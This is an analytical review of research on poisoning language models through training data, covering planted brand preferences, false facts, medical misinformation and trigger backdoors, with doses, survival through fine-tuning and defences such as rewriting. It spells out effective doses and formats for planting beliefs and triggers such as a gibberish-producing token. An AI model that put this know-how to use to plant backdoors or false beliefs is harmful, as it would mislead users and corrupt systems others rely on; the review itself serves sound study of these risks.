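In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) tested models on 8,000 questions covering more than 300 topics and found them relatively consistent across paraphrases, related questions, answer formats and four languages. This conflicts with Röttger and colleagues' findings less than it seems to, because the models were less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving. Models without fine-tuning were also more consistent than fine-tuned ones, so pretraining alone can produce steady positions.

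A model can have a reliable political leaning even if its individual answers are unreliable. If it had a margin of 0.5 towards the left-leaning answer on each of the 62 statements in the Political Compass Test, it would give that answer to each one only 62% of the time, but would lean left on more than half of them in about 97% of tests. This may be why a 2024 study by Rozado, which *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites in defence of the test, found that models lean in the same direction on different questionnaires. A poisoner could flip one such answer with a small change in its margin, but would have to change many answers to reverse the overall leaning.

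These 2024 results describe models that are now old. *Utility Engineering* (2025) argues that models' preferences become more coherent as they become more capable. It tests whether a model's stated choices between scenarios fit a single utility function, which assigns each outcome a value. Röttger and colleagues' objection to questionnaires also applies here, because choices made in an artificial format may not carry over to ordinary use.

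In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) answered part of this objection by making 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. They too found that more capable models had more coherent preferences, and they also found that those preferences were stronger. However, they studied choices between tasks, such as whether models avoid tedious work, and a model's views on taxation might not follow the same trend.

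A model's preferences can be coherent but weak. A model that prefers A to B 55% of the time, B to C 55% of the time and A to C 60% of the time fits a single scale almost perfectly, though each preference is slight. The growing strength of preferences that Wang and colleagues report is more relevant to poisoning. On contested political questions, a current chatbot may also have learned to stay neutral, so its replies could hide any preference in its probabilities.

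### Famous brands and unknown rivals

The usual counterargument to weak priors is that models favour famous brands. Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and Kim (2024), in *Global is Good, Local is Bad?*, tested GPT-4o and three small open models and found that they tended to link global brands with positive words and local ones with negative words. The effect was often larger when the text said "global brand" or "local brand" instead of naming a brand, so the amount of text about each company can't be the only cause. But when a prompt gave the buyer's country and offered a choice between a global and a local brand, three of the four models chose the local one at least 75% of the time.

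Newer models still have clear favourites, but these are often not the biggest names. Parikh found that the models mostly picked smaller brands with a specialist following. Malthouse and colleagues found little systematic relationship between how readily consumers think of a brand and how prominently models recommend it, except to some extent for cruises. Google search interest best predicted prominence (correlation 0.63), and advertising spending added almost nothing once they accounted for the other measures. Search interest may be a rough proxy for how much people write about a brand, but the researchers did not measure training text and make no causal claim.

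Some firm preferences have little to do with fame. When Parikh asked models to recommend an AI assistant, Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers, while other developers' models named it in 15%. Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* that the American models GPT and Gemini markedly favoured American brands and cultural products, while the Chinese model DeepSeek was more balanced.

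The strongest evidence that models favor familiar brand names comes from Chu and Hou's *Incumbent Advantage* (2026). They gave three commercial models lists of ten skincare products with identical ratings, prices and descriptions. One product had a real brand name, such as CeraVe, and the other nine had invented names. The models chose the real brand in all 670 valid trials.

A small rating advantage was enough to overturn this seemingly unshakeable preference. When Chu and Hou gave an invented brand a better rating, it won half the time with an advantage of about 0.075 stars. With the smallest advantage they tested, it won 92% of the time with GPT-4o mini but only 22% with Claude Sonnet.

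The experiment shows that a model can give the same answer in every run and still change it after seeing a small amount of new evidence. Because the ratings were in the prompt, the experiment doesn't show how the models would respond to planted training text. The rivals were also invented, so the models had read nothing about them in training. The training data would contain some support for a real but obscure brand, and much more for a well-known competitor.

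Starting margins therefore differ widely from brand to brand. A company that wants to move from second to first among the leading headphone brands may need only a small change in the model's preferences. Black+Decker, which appeared on none of the 240 lists of drills, would have to overcome a large margin. The clean baselines of Graf and colleagues, slightly above 50%, don't show which case is more common. If the poisoner's choices are unrelated to the model's preferences, the baseline will be about 50% whether those preferences are weak or strong.

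## What have pretraining experiments on paired comparisons found?

The margins of unpoisoned models vary so widely from brand to brand that they can't settle whether opinions are easier to poison than facts. A more direct test is to train one model from scratch on text that includes planted comparisons, train another without them, and compare their answers. Zhang and colleagues did this for products and facts together, and Graf and colleagues did it for products alone, but at several doses. Both groups found that planted comparisons shift a model's answers, but they got different results on how much of the shift remains after the model is trained to be an assistant.

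### A hundred comparisons in one model

Zhang and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, using the open code behind the first OLMo models. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens, about 5% of a full OLMo training run, and 0.1% of those tokens were poison.

The poison consisted of short dialogues in which a user asks for a comparison and an assistant gives one. Half of the 100 comparisons were between rival products, such as Netflix and Amazon Prime Video, or Fitbit and Garmin. For these, the researchers picked the brand to promote at random. The other half had factual answers, and the researchers always promoted the wrong answer. According to the planted dialogues, Napoleon was born before Julius Caesar, Europe is larger than Africa, and a hippopotamus weighs more than an elephant.

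OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 50 questions for each pair and two replies to each question, one favouring the planted answer and one favouring its rival. The researchers put 40 of the questions into the training data with the reply favouring the planted answer, and held back 10 for testing. They wrote the dialogues in the chat formats of five existing models. They avoided the format their own models would later use as assistants, because a real poisoner wouldn't know it.

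A model's score is the percentage of held-out questions on which it gave the planted reply a higher probability than the rival reply, however small the margin. The effect of the poison is the difference between this score and that of a clean model of the same size.

Before scoring the models, Zhang and colleagues turned them into assistants. They ran SFT on OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations meant to teach helpfulness, and on the better replies in HH-RLHF, which they used to teach safety. They then ran DPO on the same two datasets.

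The models' answers shifted towards the planted ones on both product and factual comparisons, and the shift persisted after SFT and DPO. The researchers published the increases in bar charts rather than a table, and the charts' scale ends at 25 percentage points, so the poison probably raised the score by no more than that in any model. The researchers didn't claim that either kind of comparison shifted more than the other.

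The researchers also published a few of the models' replies. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model that had gone through SFT and DPO answered a user that Texas is slightly smaller than California, and gave their areas as 121,500 and 126,500 square miles. Both figures are too small, and the one for Texas is less than half its true area. The researchers' example of a planted reply is a single sentence with no numbers, so the model probably made up the areas to fit the false claim. Its reply also described Texas as more densely populated than California, which is false even with the invented areas (about 240 people per square mile against 310).

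All 100 comparisons seem to have shared the 0.1% dose, so the dose per claim was much smaller. The researchers planned to release 105 saved models, covering seven kinds of poisoning, five model sizes and three stages of training. Six of the seven kinds involve a trigger (four doses of an attack that produces gibberish, and one dose each of two other attacks), which leaves one for all the products and facts together. If the researchers divided the 100 million poisoned tokens evenly, each comparison got about a million, and each of its 40 training questions got about 25,000. A dialogue of this kind takes up perhaps 50 tokens, so each one would have appeared about 500 times in a model's training data.

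### Why this was not a fair contest

The experiment planted the products and the facts in the same models and in the same style, which gives it a big advantage over any comparison between separate studies. But the score doesn't measure the two kinds of question in the same way, so the results don't establish that facts are about as easy to poison as opinions.

Because the promoted brand is chosen at random, a clean model should already prefer it in about half of the product pairs, so poisoning can raise that share by at most about 50 points. A clean model should prefer a false fact less than half the time, so that score can rise further, but poisoning also has to shift the model's preference more before it picks the false answer.

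These two differences can cancel out. Suppose, as an invented example, that the starting margins within each group of questions are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, and that the poison shifts every margin by 1 towards the planted answer. The score then rises by the share of questions whose margin crosses zero.

| Group of questions | Average starting margin | Planted answer preferred before | Planted answer preferred after |
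|---|---|---|---|
| Products, with the brand chosen at random | 0 | 50% | 69% |
| Facts that the model holds weakly | 1 behind | 31% | 50% |
| Facts that the model holds firmly | 7 behind | 0.02% | 0.1% |

Products and weakly held facts both gain 19 points, while firmly held facts gain almost nothing. So if an experiment finds similar increases for products and facts, it may only be because its models held those facts weakly.

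These models probably knew fewer facts than fully trained ones. They had read only 5% of the usual amount of text, so they had seen a fact such as the height of Everest stated far fewer times. Even the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on eight standard benchmarks, compared with 63% for the fully trained OLMo model of the same size. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the scores were 81% and 93%. Zhang and colleagues considered the gap small enough for their models to be reasonable stand-ins for fully trained ones. That seems fair for testing a trigger that produces gibberish, but less so for testing whether knowledge protects a model from poisoning.

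The held-out questions may also have been easier for facts. The published questions about printers ask about reliability, ink and high-volume printing, and one about cars asks about roadside assistance. A new question about HP may therefore require the model to extend its preference to a quality the poison didn't mention. There are few ways to ask whether Newton or Feynman made his discoveries first, so a held-out question about a fact is closer to a paraphrase of a training question. This is a guess from a handful of examples, but if it is right, the test made facts look easier to poison than they were.

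Zhang and colleagues also tested these comparisons at only one dose. Because pretraining is expensive, they tried smaller doses only for their most effective attack, the gibberish attack. If one dose shifts answers to both opinion and factual questions, it can't show which would have shifted at a lower dose. A tenth or a hundredth of the dose might have changed the answers about printers but not those about mountains, or it might have changed neither.

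### Three pairs of brands at three doses

Graf and colleagues varied the dose but tested none of the factual pairs. They used three of Zhang and colleagues' product pairs, promoting Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, and Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 questions and answers by hand, giving different reasons for the preference, such as safety, cost or comfort. They put 40 of these into the training data and tested the model on the other 20.

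They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, or about 2.6 billion tokens for the smallest model and 52 billion for the largest. Each model's training data contained poison for only one pair of brands, which made up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the tokens. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, that is about 52 million, 5.2 million or 520,000 tokens. The smallest of these doses is half of what Zhang and colleagues used for each comparison, and the largest is about 50 times what they used.

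After pretraining, the researchers ran SFT on unpoisoned chat and safety data but didn't run DPO. They scored the models in much the same way as Zhang and colleagues. The table gives the averages for the three pairs. The "clean" columns show how often an unpoisoned model preferred the promoted brand, and the other columns show how many percentage points each dose added.

| Parameters | Clean, before SFT | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | Clean, after SFT | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
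|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 55.3% | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | 56.5% | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | 53.2% | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | 55.1% | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | 53.3% | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | 54.8% | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | 52.1% | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | 53.5% | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 52.5% | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | 51.3% | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

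Before SFT, 520,000 planted tokens raised the largest model's preference for the promoted brand by 11.2 points. This supports one part of the common claim, which is that a small amount of text can shift an opinion, at least in a model that has only been pretrained.

The effect also levelled off. Ten times as much text brought the increase in the largest model to 18.7 points, and a hundred times as much brought it to 19.0. At the highest dose, models of every size preferred the promoted brand on 71% to 74% of the questions. This plateau is odd, because the largest model had read each of the 40 planted items about 26,000 times (assuming 50 tokens per item). The three pairs may have behaved differently. For example, if two of them reached 95% and the third stayed at 30%, the average would be 73%. The averages don't show whether this happened, but a preference that held through 52 million tokens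 of planted text would be a good example of a firmly held opinion.

After SFT, most of the effect was gone. In the largest model, the highest dose added 2.6 points and the lowest added 2.3. The smallest model kept about 40% of its increase from the highest dose, while the 1.3-billion-parameter model kept about 14% and the 709-million-parameter model about 4%.

It's hard to tell how much the remaining increases mean, because each average comes from only 60 questions, 20 for each of three pairs. If every question counted as a win or a loss, one question would be worth 1.7 points, so an increase of 2.6 points would come from one or two questions. All 15 increases after SFT are positive, which is some evidence that the poison had an effect, but weaker evidence than 15 independent results would be, because the three doses at each size share one clean model and every figure uses the same three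 pairs. If a clean model happened to score low, all three doses compared with it would look effective.

It is also unclear how new the test questions were. The paper's main text reports 60 items for each pair, but its appendix describes 20 sets of content that fit three formats. If the 60 items are those 20 sets in three formats, some test questions may have repeated the content of training questions in slightly different words.

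### Plainer text and automatic rewriting

Dialogues that label the user and the assistant are easy to spot in web text, so Graf and colleagues tried two plainer formats at the highest dose. One marked the question and the answer with Q and A, and the other had no labels. Before SFT, praise for a brand had almost the same effect in all three formats. The largest model gained 19.0 points from the labelled dialogues, 19.3 from the Q and A format and 18.2 from the text without labels.

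After SFT, the increases in the largest model were 2.6, 2.2 and −0.3 points. In the smallest model, the text without labels produced a larger increase than the labelled dialogues (9.0 points versus 7.4). The effect of text without labels may therefore shrink faster as models get larger, but differences of two or three points are too small to trust with so few test questions.

Some developers now use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested this on pages containing several kinds of poison, telling GPT-4o mini to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Claims that one brand or thing is better than another survived in 65.3% of 300 documents, but only 34.3% still had the question-and-answer format.

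Triggers survived rewriting much less often than ordinary claims. In documents meant to make a model answer harmful requests, the harmful content survived 70% of the time but the trigger phrase only 6.7%. Random characters, which an attacker would use to teach a model to produce gibberish, survived in 1.2% of documents. Rewriting is therefore a fairly good defence against triggers but a poor one against ordinary claims, because a paraphrase is supposed to keep the meaning.

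Rewriting might protect facts better than opinions. A model that has learned that Everest is taller than Mont Blanc could correct a sentence claiming the opposite, but it would have no factual basis for correcting one that calls Citroen's seats more comfortable than Renault's. Graf and colleagues didn't report results for false facts separately, so this is only a possibility.

### Why the studies disagree about persistence

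Zhang and colleagues concluded that planted preferences persist through post-training, whereas Graf and colleagues found that SFT removed most of them. Part of the disagreement is over the word "persistent". Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if it has any measurable effect after SFT and DPO, so an increase of 2.6 points would qualify if the test could detect it. But the effects they saw were probably larger, because their chart's scale goes up to 25 points, far more than increases of two or three points would need.

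The dose doesn't explain this. Graf and colleagues' largest model was trained on about 50 times as much text for its one pair as Zhang and colleagues' models were for each of theirs, yet it kept very little of the effect. DPO doesn't explain it either, because only Zhang and colleagues used it, and an extra stage of clean training would be expected to remove more of the poison.

The chat formats are a more likely explanation. Graf and colleagues tested each model in the same format as its poison before SFT and in an assistant's chat format afterwards, so some of the drop may come from the change of format and not from SFT's effect on the preference. A model might still favour Citroen in a dialogue laid out like the planted ones, but not in the new layout. Zhang and colleagues spread their poison over five formats, which could have taught a preference that depended less on any one of them.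 They didn't test this, but a poisoner who writes many kinds of text about a brand would get any such benefit without trying.

Repetition might also matter. At the highest dose, Graf and colleagues' largest model was trained on the same 40 items tens of thousands of times, and it may have memorised the sentences without forming a general preference for the brand. Zhang and colleagues' models were trained on 4,000 different dialogues, each perhaps 500 times. But each pair had only 40 dialogues, the same number of items as Graf and colleagues used, so the extra variety came from other pairs and may not have helped.

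The SFT data and settings differed too. Zhang and colleagues used conversations from OpenAssistant and HH-RLHF, while Graf and colleagues made two passes over the chat and safety parts of a newer collection. Longer or more intensive SFT would change the weights more and could erase more of what the model learned in pretraining. Neither group varied the amount of SFT, so these experiments don't show how much it takes to remove a planted preference.

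Graf and colleagues' results suggest that larger models lose more of the effect, which would be reassuring because commercial models are far larger than any of these. But they trained their larger models on proportionally more text, so the cause could be model size or longer training. Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens and saw no clear pattern with size, even though their largest model was five times larger than Graf and colleagues' largest.

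I think the smaller effect is the less certain of the two, because it comes from only three pairs of brands and one SFT recipe.

### The 250-document figure

The experiments in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* tested triggers, although people often quote the finding that 250 documents can poison a model of any size as though it applied to product and political questions. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by `<SUDO>` and several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger.

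Souly and colleagues trained 72 models this way, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They detected gibberish by measuring perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 after the trigger means that the writing has visibly broken down. With 250 documents, or about 420,000 tokens, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size, while 100 documents weren't enough.

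The number of poisoned documents needed probably stays constant because a trigger has no competing text, so this may not hold for printers, where more training text also brings more praise for the rival brand.

The researchers also poisoned models during fine-tuning, and this experiment has the same limitation. They trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack's success rate. But the added examples were ordinary harmless requests, unrelated to the planted behaviour. The clean examples that came closest to competing with it were refusals of harmful requests without the trigger, and the researchers kept these equal in number to the poisoned ones. So they didn't test what happens when the amount of competing text grows and the amount of poison doesn't.

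Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, cautions that the pattern may not hold for more complex behaviours. The researchers also didn't test whether these backdoors would survive post-training. Further training on clean text gradually weakened a different trigger, which they had planted in a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch its output from English to German.

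Counting documents is also misleading because documents differ in length. Anthropic points out that an attacker who could get one page into the training data could make it longer. The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens, or 420,000 in total, while the comments in Graf and colleagues' study were about 50 tokens long. So 250 such comments would contain only about 12,500 tokens, less than half of the 26,000 that raised the preference of Graf and colleagues' smallest model by 3 points. Matching the 420,000 tokens would take about 8,400 comments.

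Zhang and colleagues tested both triggers and ordinary comparisons in one set of models, so the results can be roughly compared. A gibberish trigger planted with a million tokens, 0.001% of the training data, clearly worked and survived SFT and DPO. With 100 million tokens, the trigger produced gibberish in response to up to 100% of prompts, and 10 million worked about as well. The product and factual comparisons also got about a million tokens each, but the planted answers gained at most about 25 points. The trigger seems to have been easier to plant, although the two scores measure different things and the product score couldn't have risen by more than about 50 points.

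However, the number of planted tokens may matter more than their percentage for some opinions too. Several of Graf and colleagues' models were trained on about the same amount of poison but very different amounts of clean text. The following table pairs these models, using their results before SFT.

| Planted tokens | Smaller model | Increase | Larger model, with 9 to 11 times as much training text | Increase |
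|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.27 million | 65 million parameters | +9.5 | 709 million parameters | +11.1 |
| About 0.56 million | 150 million parameters | +16.0 | 1.3 billion parameters | +11.2 |
| About 2.7 million | 65 million parameters | +18.6 | 709 million parameters | +17.6 |
| About 5.6 million | 150 million parameters | +20.1 | 1.3 billion parameters | +18.7 |

If competing text had grown in proportion to the training data and the models had simply counted texts, the increase in the first row would have fallen from 9.5 points to about 1, but it didn't fall at all. In the other rows, the increase fell by 1 to 5 points, much less than expected from counting.

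One explanation is that very little text compares Citroen with Renault, even in 52 billion tokens, so the planted text had almost no competition. In that case these brand pairs behave a bit like triggers, and a poisoner wouldn't need much more text for a larger model. Another explanation is that larger models learn more from each example, which would make up for the dilution. This would also apply to well-documented facts, but the first explanation wouldn't, because text that states or implies the height of Everest is common, and the amount grows with the training data. Neither study can separate the two explanations, because Graf and colleagues planted no facts and Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text.

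After SFT, the effect is also no longer constant across model sizes. The planted text in the first row adds 5.5 points to the smaller model's score but only 1.5 to the larger one's.

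## How hard is it to make a model believe a false fact?

The pretraining experiments planted some false facts, such as Texas being smaller than California, but their models were trained on too little text to learn many facts firmly. Three other groups planted falsehoods that had to compete with correct information. Two started from finished models that could already give many of the right answers, and the third added medical misinformation to pretraining data that also contained a lot of real medical literature. All three groups changed the models' answers, but how well the false answers held up depended mostly on how much other information they contradicted.

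### Fifty-two well-known facts

Churina and colleagues continued pretraining four open Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on text about 52 facts. They took general-knowledge questions from psychology research and added some from mathematics, chemistry and translation. GPT-5 suggested a believable wrong answer to each question, and the researchers checked these by hand. For example, the wrong answer for the capital of France was Marseille, and the wrong answer for the fastest animal was the tiger.

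The training text covered each fact in many styles, including social media posts, encyclopedia entries and news reports. Some passages gave the right answer and others the wrong one, and the researchers varied the proportions. Training took about 12,000 steps of four passages each, which comes to roughly 900 passages, or up to 240,000 tokens, about each fact.

The table shows results at the end of training. The margin compares the scores of each answer's first token, averaged over the 52 facts. A negative margin means the model favours the falsehood on average.

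| Share of false passages | Replies that gave the false answer, across model sizes | Average margin, 3-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% to 9% | +3 to +4 |
| 50% | 27% to 33% | −1.5 |
| 90% | over 55% | −4.5 |
| 100% | over 55% | −7.3 |

The highest rate of false answers was about 64%, in the 7-billion-parameter model. The paper's abstract implies that a 50% share was enough to flip over 55% of the answers, but in the detailed results, flipping that many took a 90% share.

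The models in the 10% row were trained on nine true statements for every false one, and the true ones probably strengthened the right answers, so that result is less reassuring than it looks. A poisoner would struggle to reach a 10% share on the web, where almost every page that names the French capital gets it right.

The counting formula predicts an average margin of +2.2 at a 10% share, 0 at 50% and −2.2 at 90% (the natural logarithms of 9, 1 and 1/9) if the models match the proportions in the new text. The measured margins were more extreme at both ends, and at 50% they leaned towards the falsehood. If earlier training had protected these facts, an even mixture should have left the truth ahead. However, the average covers wide differences between facts. At a 50% share, about 30% of the replies were wrong and 25% to 35% were ambiguous, so the models probably still gave more right answers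 than wrong ones.

In the 3-billion-parameter model trained only on false passages, about two-thirds of the fall in the average margin took place in the first tenth of training. The margin was +0.5 after 100 steps, −4.8 after 1,161 and −7.3 after 11,610. Individual answers flipped suddenly, which the average doesn't show. Churina and colleagues put the first visible shift at around 1,000 steps, which they equate with about 100,000 tokens. But at their stated 1,024 tokens per step, 1,000 steps is about a million tokens, or 20,000 per fact. Some answers flipped much sooner. The 7-billion-parameter model answered that 5 × 6 is 25 after 100 steps of false text, or about eight passages per fact.

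If models hedge when they have read both versions of a fact, ambiguous replies should have been most common when true and false passages were evenly mixed. Their frequency hardly varied and fell slightly at the highest shares of false passages, so false answers mostly replaced true ones. But "ambiguous" covered any reply that matched neither answer, including garbled ones. For example, before any poisoning, a model asked to give the name of the rubber object in hockey as structured data answered 42. Some ambiguous replies were therefore failures to follow instructions, which could hide a change in real hedging.

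### Did famous facts really move more?

Churina and colleagues found that well-known facts moved further than specialised ones. This counts against the idea that competing text protects a fact, but the published evidence for the finding is thin. They list the most and least stable items by question number, and mostly the same numbers recur across model sizes and false shares, so something about the items seems to matter. But only two of the recurring numbers can be matched to a question elsewhere in the paper. The cheetah question was among the most stable and the hockey puck question was among the least. Both are concrete and well known, so they don't support a general rule about famous facts.

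The puck example was also unusual because the planted answer, "ball", is true of a related game. Several of the planted passages describe street hockey, which people do play with a ball. A model's training data would have contained plenty of text linking hockey with balls, but very little calling the tiger the fastest animal.

The hockey question also shows that a flip can be partial. The researchers asked it in ten formats at the first checkpoint they counted as poisoned. The model said "ball" in five, described or named a disc, which is what a puck is, in four, and wrote nonsense in one. Its answers were already inconsistent before poisoning, when it answered "puck" to a direct question but said no when asked whether a puck was the right object. A single margin can't capture this variation, and a small model may not firmly know even a famous fact in every wording.

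### Four grades of falsehood

Slocum and colleagues sorted their 24 false claims into four grades of plausibility.

| Grade | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS, a group of emerging economies, in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022 | News about that event |
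| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Chemistry, if someone looks closely |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic physics |

All four examples are checkable facts. News archives confirm that Johnson joined LIV Golf, and any physics textbook gives the correct law of gravity. Yet the four grades gave different results, which suggests that having a right answer is not enough to protect a fact during training.

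For each claim, the researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on 40,000 synthetic documents averaging about 500 tokens. The total, 20 million tokens, is about 20 times as much text as Zhang and colleagues used for each comparison in their pretraining experiment. The researchers also mixed in 40,000 ordinary web documents, because models trained only on the synthetic documents tended to bring up the claim unprompted. For example, a model that had learned a false story about an ALS drug mentioned it when asked about careers in health policy. The web documents were not about the claims, so almost nothing in the new training text contradicted them.

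The first tests checked whether the model would use a false claim without being asked about it directly. In one case, the planted documents described traders unconsciously placing orders at prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. When the researchers asked the model to improve a trading program, it built this theory into the code and cited the fictional scientist credited with discovering it. In other tests, the researchers asked about a claim's consequences or requested rough estimates that depended on it. The inverse cube law, for example, affected the model's estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars. The model used most false claims consistently in practical tasks, but was less consistent with the egregious ones.

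### Holding up under questioning

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether the model would keep giving the false answers when challenged. They told it that its recent training had included something false and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. This reduced the false answers only slightly. When they asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim was true, it usually missed them, except for the least plausible claims. In the hardest test, Claude Sonnet 4 argued against the claim over four turns, pointing out the contradictions the claim caused. The poisoned model often defended the claim with details from the fictional world in its training documents.

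The researchers compared this with putting a persuasive version of the claim in the model's instructions, without any training. The instructed model used the claim about as well in practical tasks, but often abandoned it when the researchers challenged it. Text that a chatbot retrieves during a search may likewise have a shallower effect than text it was trained on, although the researchers tested instructions rather than web pages.

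Extra reasoning didn't help either. Slocum and colleagues planted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that can reason at length before answering, and encouraged it to think critically for up to about 1,200 tokens. The number of false answers hardly changed, and the model switched between the false claim and the true one in at most about 10% of its reasoning. One planted claim was that cakes should bake at 450°F rather than the usual 350°F. In one answer, the model noted that 350°F was common advice but chose 450°F. Models with more training in checking their own knowledge might do better, but the experiment didn't include any.

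The researchers also used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones using the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Probes trained on ordinary general knowledge mostly classed the planted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, except for the egregious claims.

In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues put 20 false and 20 true claims into an 8-billion-parameter model and tested whether a probe trained to detect planted falsehoods could separate them. The probe identified most of the false claims, but it missed all of those about events after the model's training cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. The model might still have treated the claims the probe identified as true, because the probe may have detected traces of the synthetic documents' wording, which expressed surprise more often than ordinary web pages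 do.

These results have two limits. The scores don't show how often a user would get a hedged answer, because the researchers left out replies when the grading model couldn't tell whether they supported the true or the false version. Hedging was common for events after the cutoff, where the poisoned model declined to answer about 20% of questions, compared with 50% for the original model. Some of the recent false claims were also easy to accept, because they denied surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria.

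Even for one egregious claim, 80% of the model's clear answers to open questions matched the falsehood after training on 40,000 different documents. The share was 50% when the model trained on only 2,000 documents, repeated to match the total amount of training. For more plausible claims, 2,000 repeated documents worked about as well as 40,000 different ones. Variety therefore seems to matter most when a claim contradicts a lot of what a model has already learned.

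In tests on open models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models took up the planted claims at least as strongly as smaller ones. The same was true of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family when finetuned on synthetic conversations. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may behave differently. But if knowledge of the world were enough protection, the larger models in these tests should have resisted better.

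### Documents that warn the reader

A person who reads "the following is false" can learn about a claim without believing it. Slocum and colleagues tested whether the same is true of models in training. They began every synthetic document with a notice that someone had inserted the document into training data to make models believe something false. A longer version listed the untrue parts, and another described the text as a fake document from "Makebelievistan".

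These warnings weakened the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. The model could understand the warnings, since it easily identified the documents as false when the researchers asked whether they were trustworthy. But next-token training doesn't require the model to judge trustworthiness, and most of the text in each document still presented the claim as true.

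Only one approach kept the model from adopting the claims. The researchers wrote the training text as conversations, with instructions telling the model that the information was false and that it should pretend otherwise. After training, without the instructions, the model did not answer as though the claims were true. The same instruction in ordinary documents blocked the egregious claims but not all of the others. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the conversations taught the model to play a role without changing how it usually answers.

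Articles that debunk a rumour might also make a model believe it, but this experiment didn't test that. Its documents gave a short warning and then asserted the claim at length, whereas a good debunking article gives the correct account and explains why the rumour is wrong.

### Do related answers follow?

If a planted falsehood also changes a model's answers to related questions, the false account is more coherent and harder for a user to catch. The evidence is mixed on whether this happens.

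When Churina and colleagues asked their models to explain a poisoned answer, the models often invented supporting details. The 7-billion-parameter model explained that helium has the atomic number 4 because it has four protons, but helium has two protons and its atomic number is 2. The question had just repeated the false atomic number, so this doesn't show that the model would have given the wrong number of protons unprompted. With more training on false text, the explanations turned into repetition or fragments. A 3-billion-parameter model that had learned that Marseille was the capital of France replied to a request for an explanation as if it were asking for travel tips on a forum.

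The two groups also found different effects across languages. Slocum and colleagues trained only on English documents, but the model gave the false answers just as often when asked in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean. Churina and colleagues' smaller models also gave fewer correct answers in Russian, but more of the replies were ambiguous instead of giving the planted answer.

A small, informal experiment measured related beliefs more directly in Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Probes estimated how strongly the models treated 20 related statements as true before and after finetuning on each of three egregious false claims. One claim was that astronomers had discovered a new dwarf planet in 2024, and a related statement was that schools had updated their science curricula in 2025. In the smaller model, related statements became more probable for all three claims. In the larger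 model, this happened clearly for only one, even though all three planted claims became more probable. Related statements initially rated almost certainly true or almost certainly false also moved more than those in the middle. The probes were imperfect and the sets of statements were small, but the results suggest that a model can adopt a falsehood and still give answers that conflict with it.

### Medical misinformation in pretraining

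Both experiments used a concentrated dose of false text, with little or no opposing text in the new data except the true passages that Churina and colleagues deliberately included. In pretraining, false statements about a subject are mixed with everything else people have written about it. Alber and colleagues (2025) tested this situation for medicine in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*.

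The researchers trained models on The Pile, a large public collection of text, and first looked at where its medical content came from. Most came from PubMed, an archive of biomedical papers and abstracts that is hard for outsiders to alter, but a significant part came from Common Crawl, a copy of much of the open web, where anyone can publish. Terms such as those for depression and strokes appeared most often, while the names of particular medicines were among the rarest. If a model's answers depend on how many texts make each claim, the same number of planted articles should have more influence on questions about an uncommon medicine than on questions about depression.

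The researchers used GPT-3.5 to generate 50,000 fake medical articles, averaging about 600 tokens, for less than $100. The articles read like research papers but gave advice that contradicted accepted practice. They then trained one clean and six poisoned 1.3-billion-parameter models on 31.4 billion tokens each. Fake articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the poisoned models' training tokens (about 157 million or 314 million). The researchers also trained 4-billion-parameter models on 104.7 billion tokens.

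Alber and colleagues tested the models by having them continue plain openings, such as the name of a disease or medicine followed by "treatment" or "risks", and reviewed hundreds of the resulting passages by hand. The poisoning used no trigger. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that a much smaller dose, 0.001% of the training data, increased harmful completions by 4.8%. It calls the test prompts adversarial, but an ordinary user might type the openings that Alber and colleagues list.

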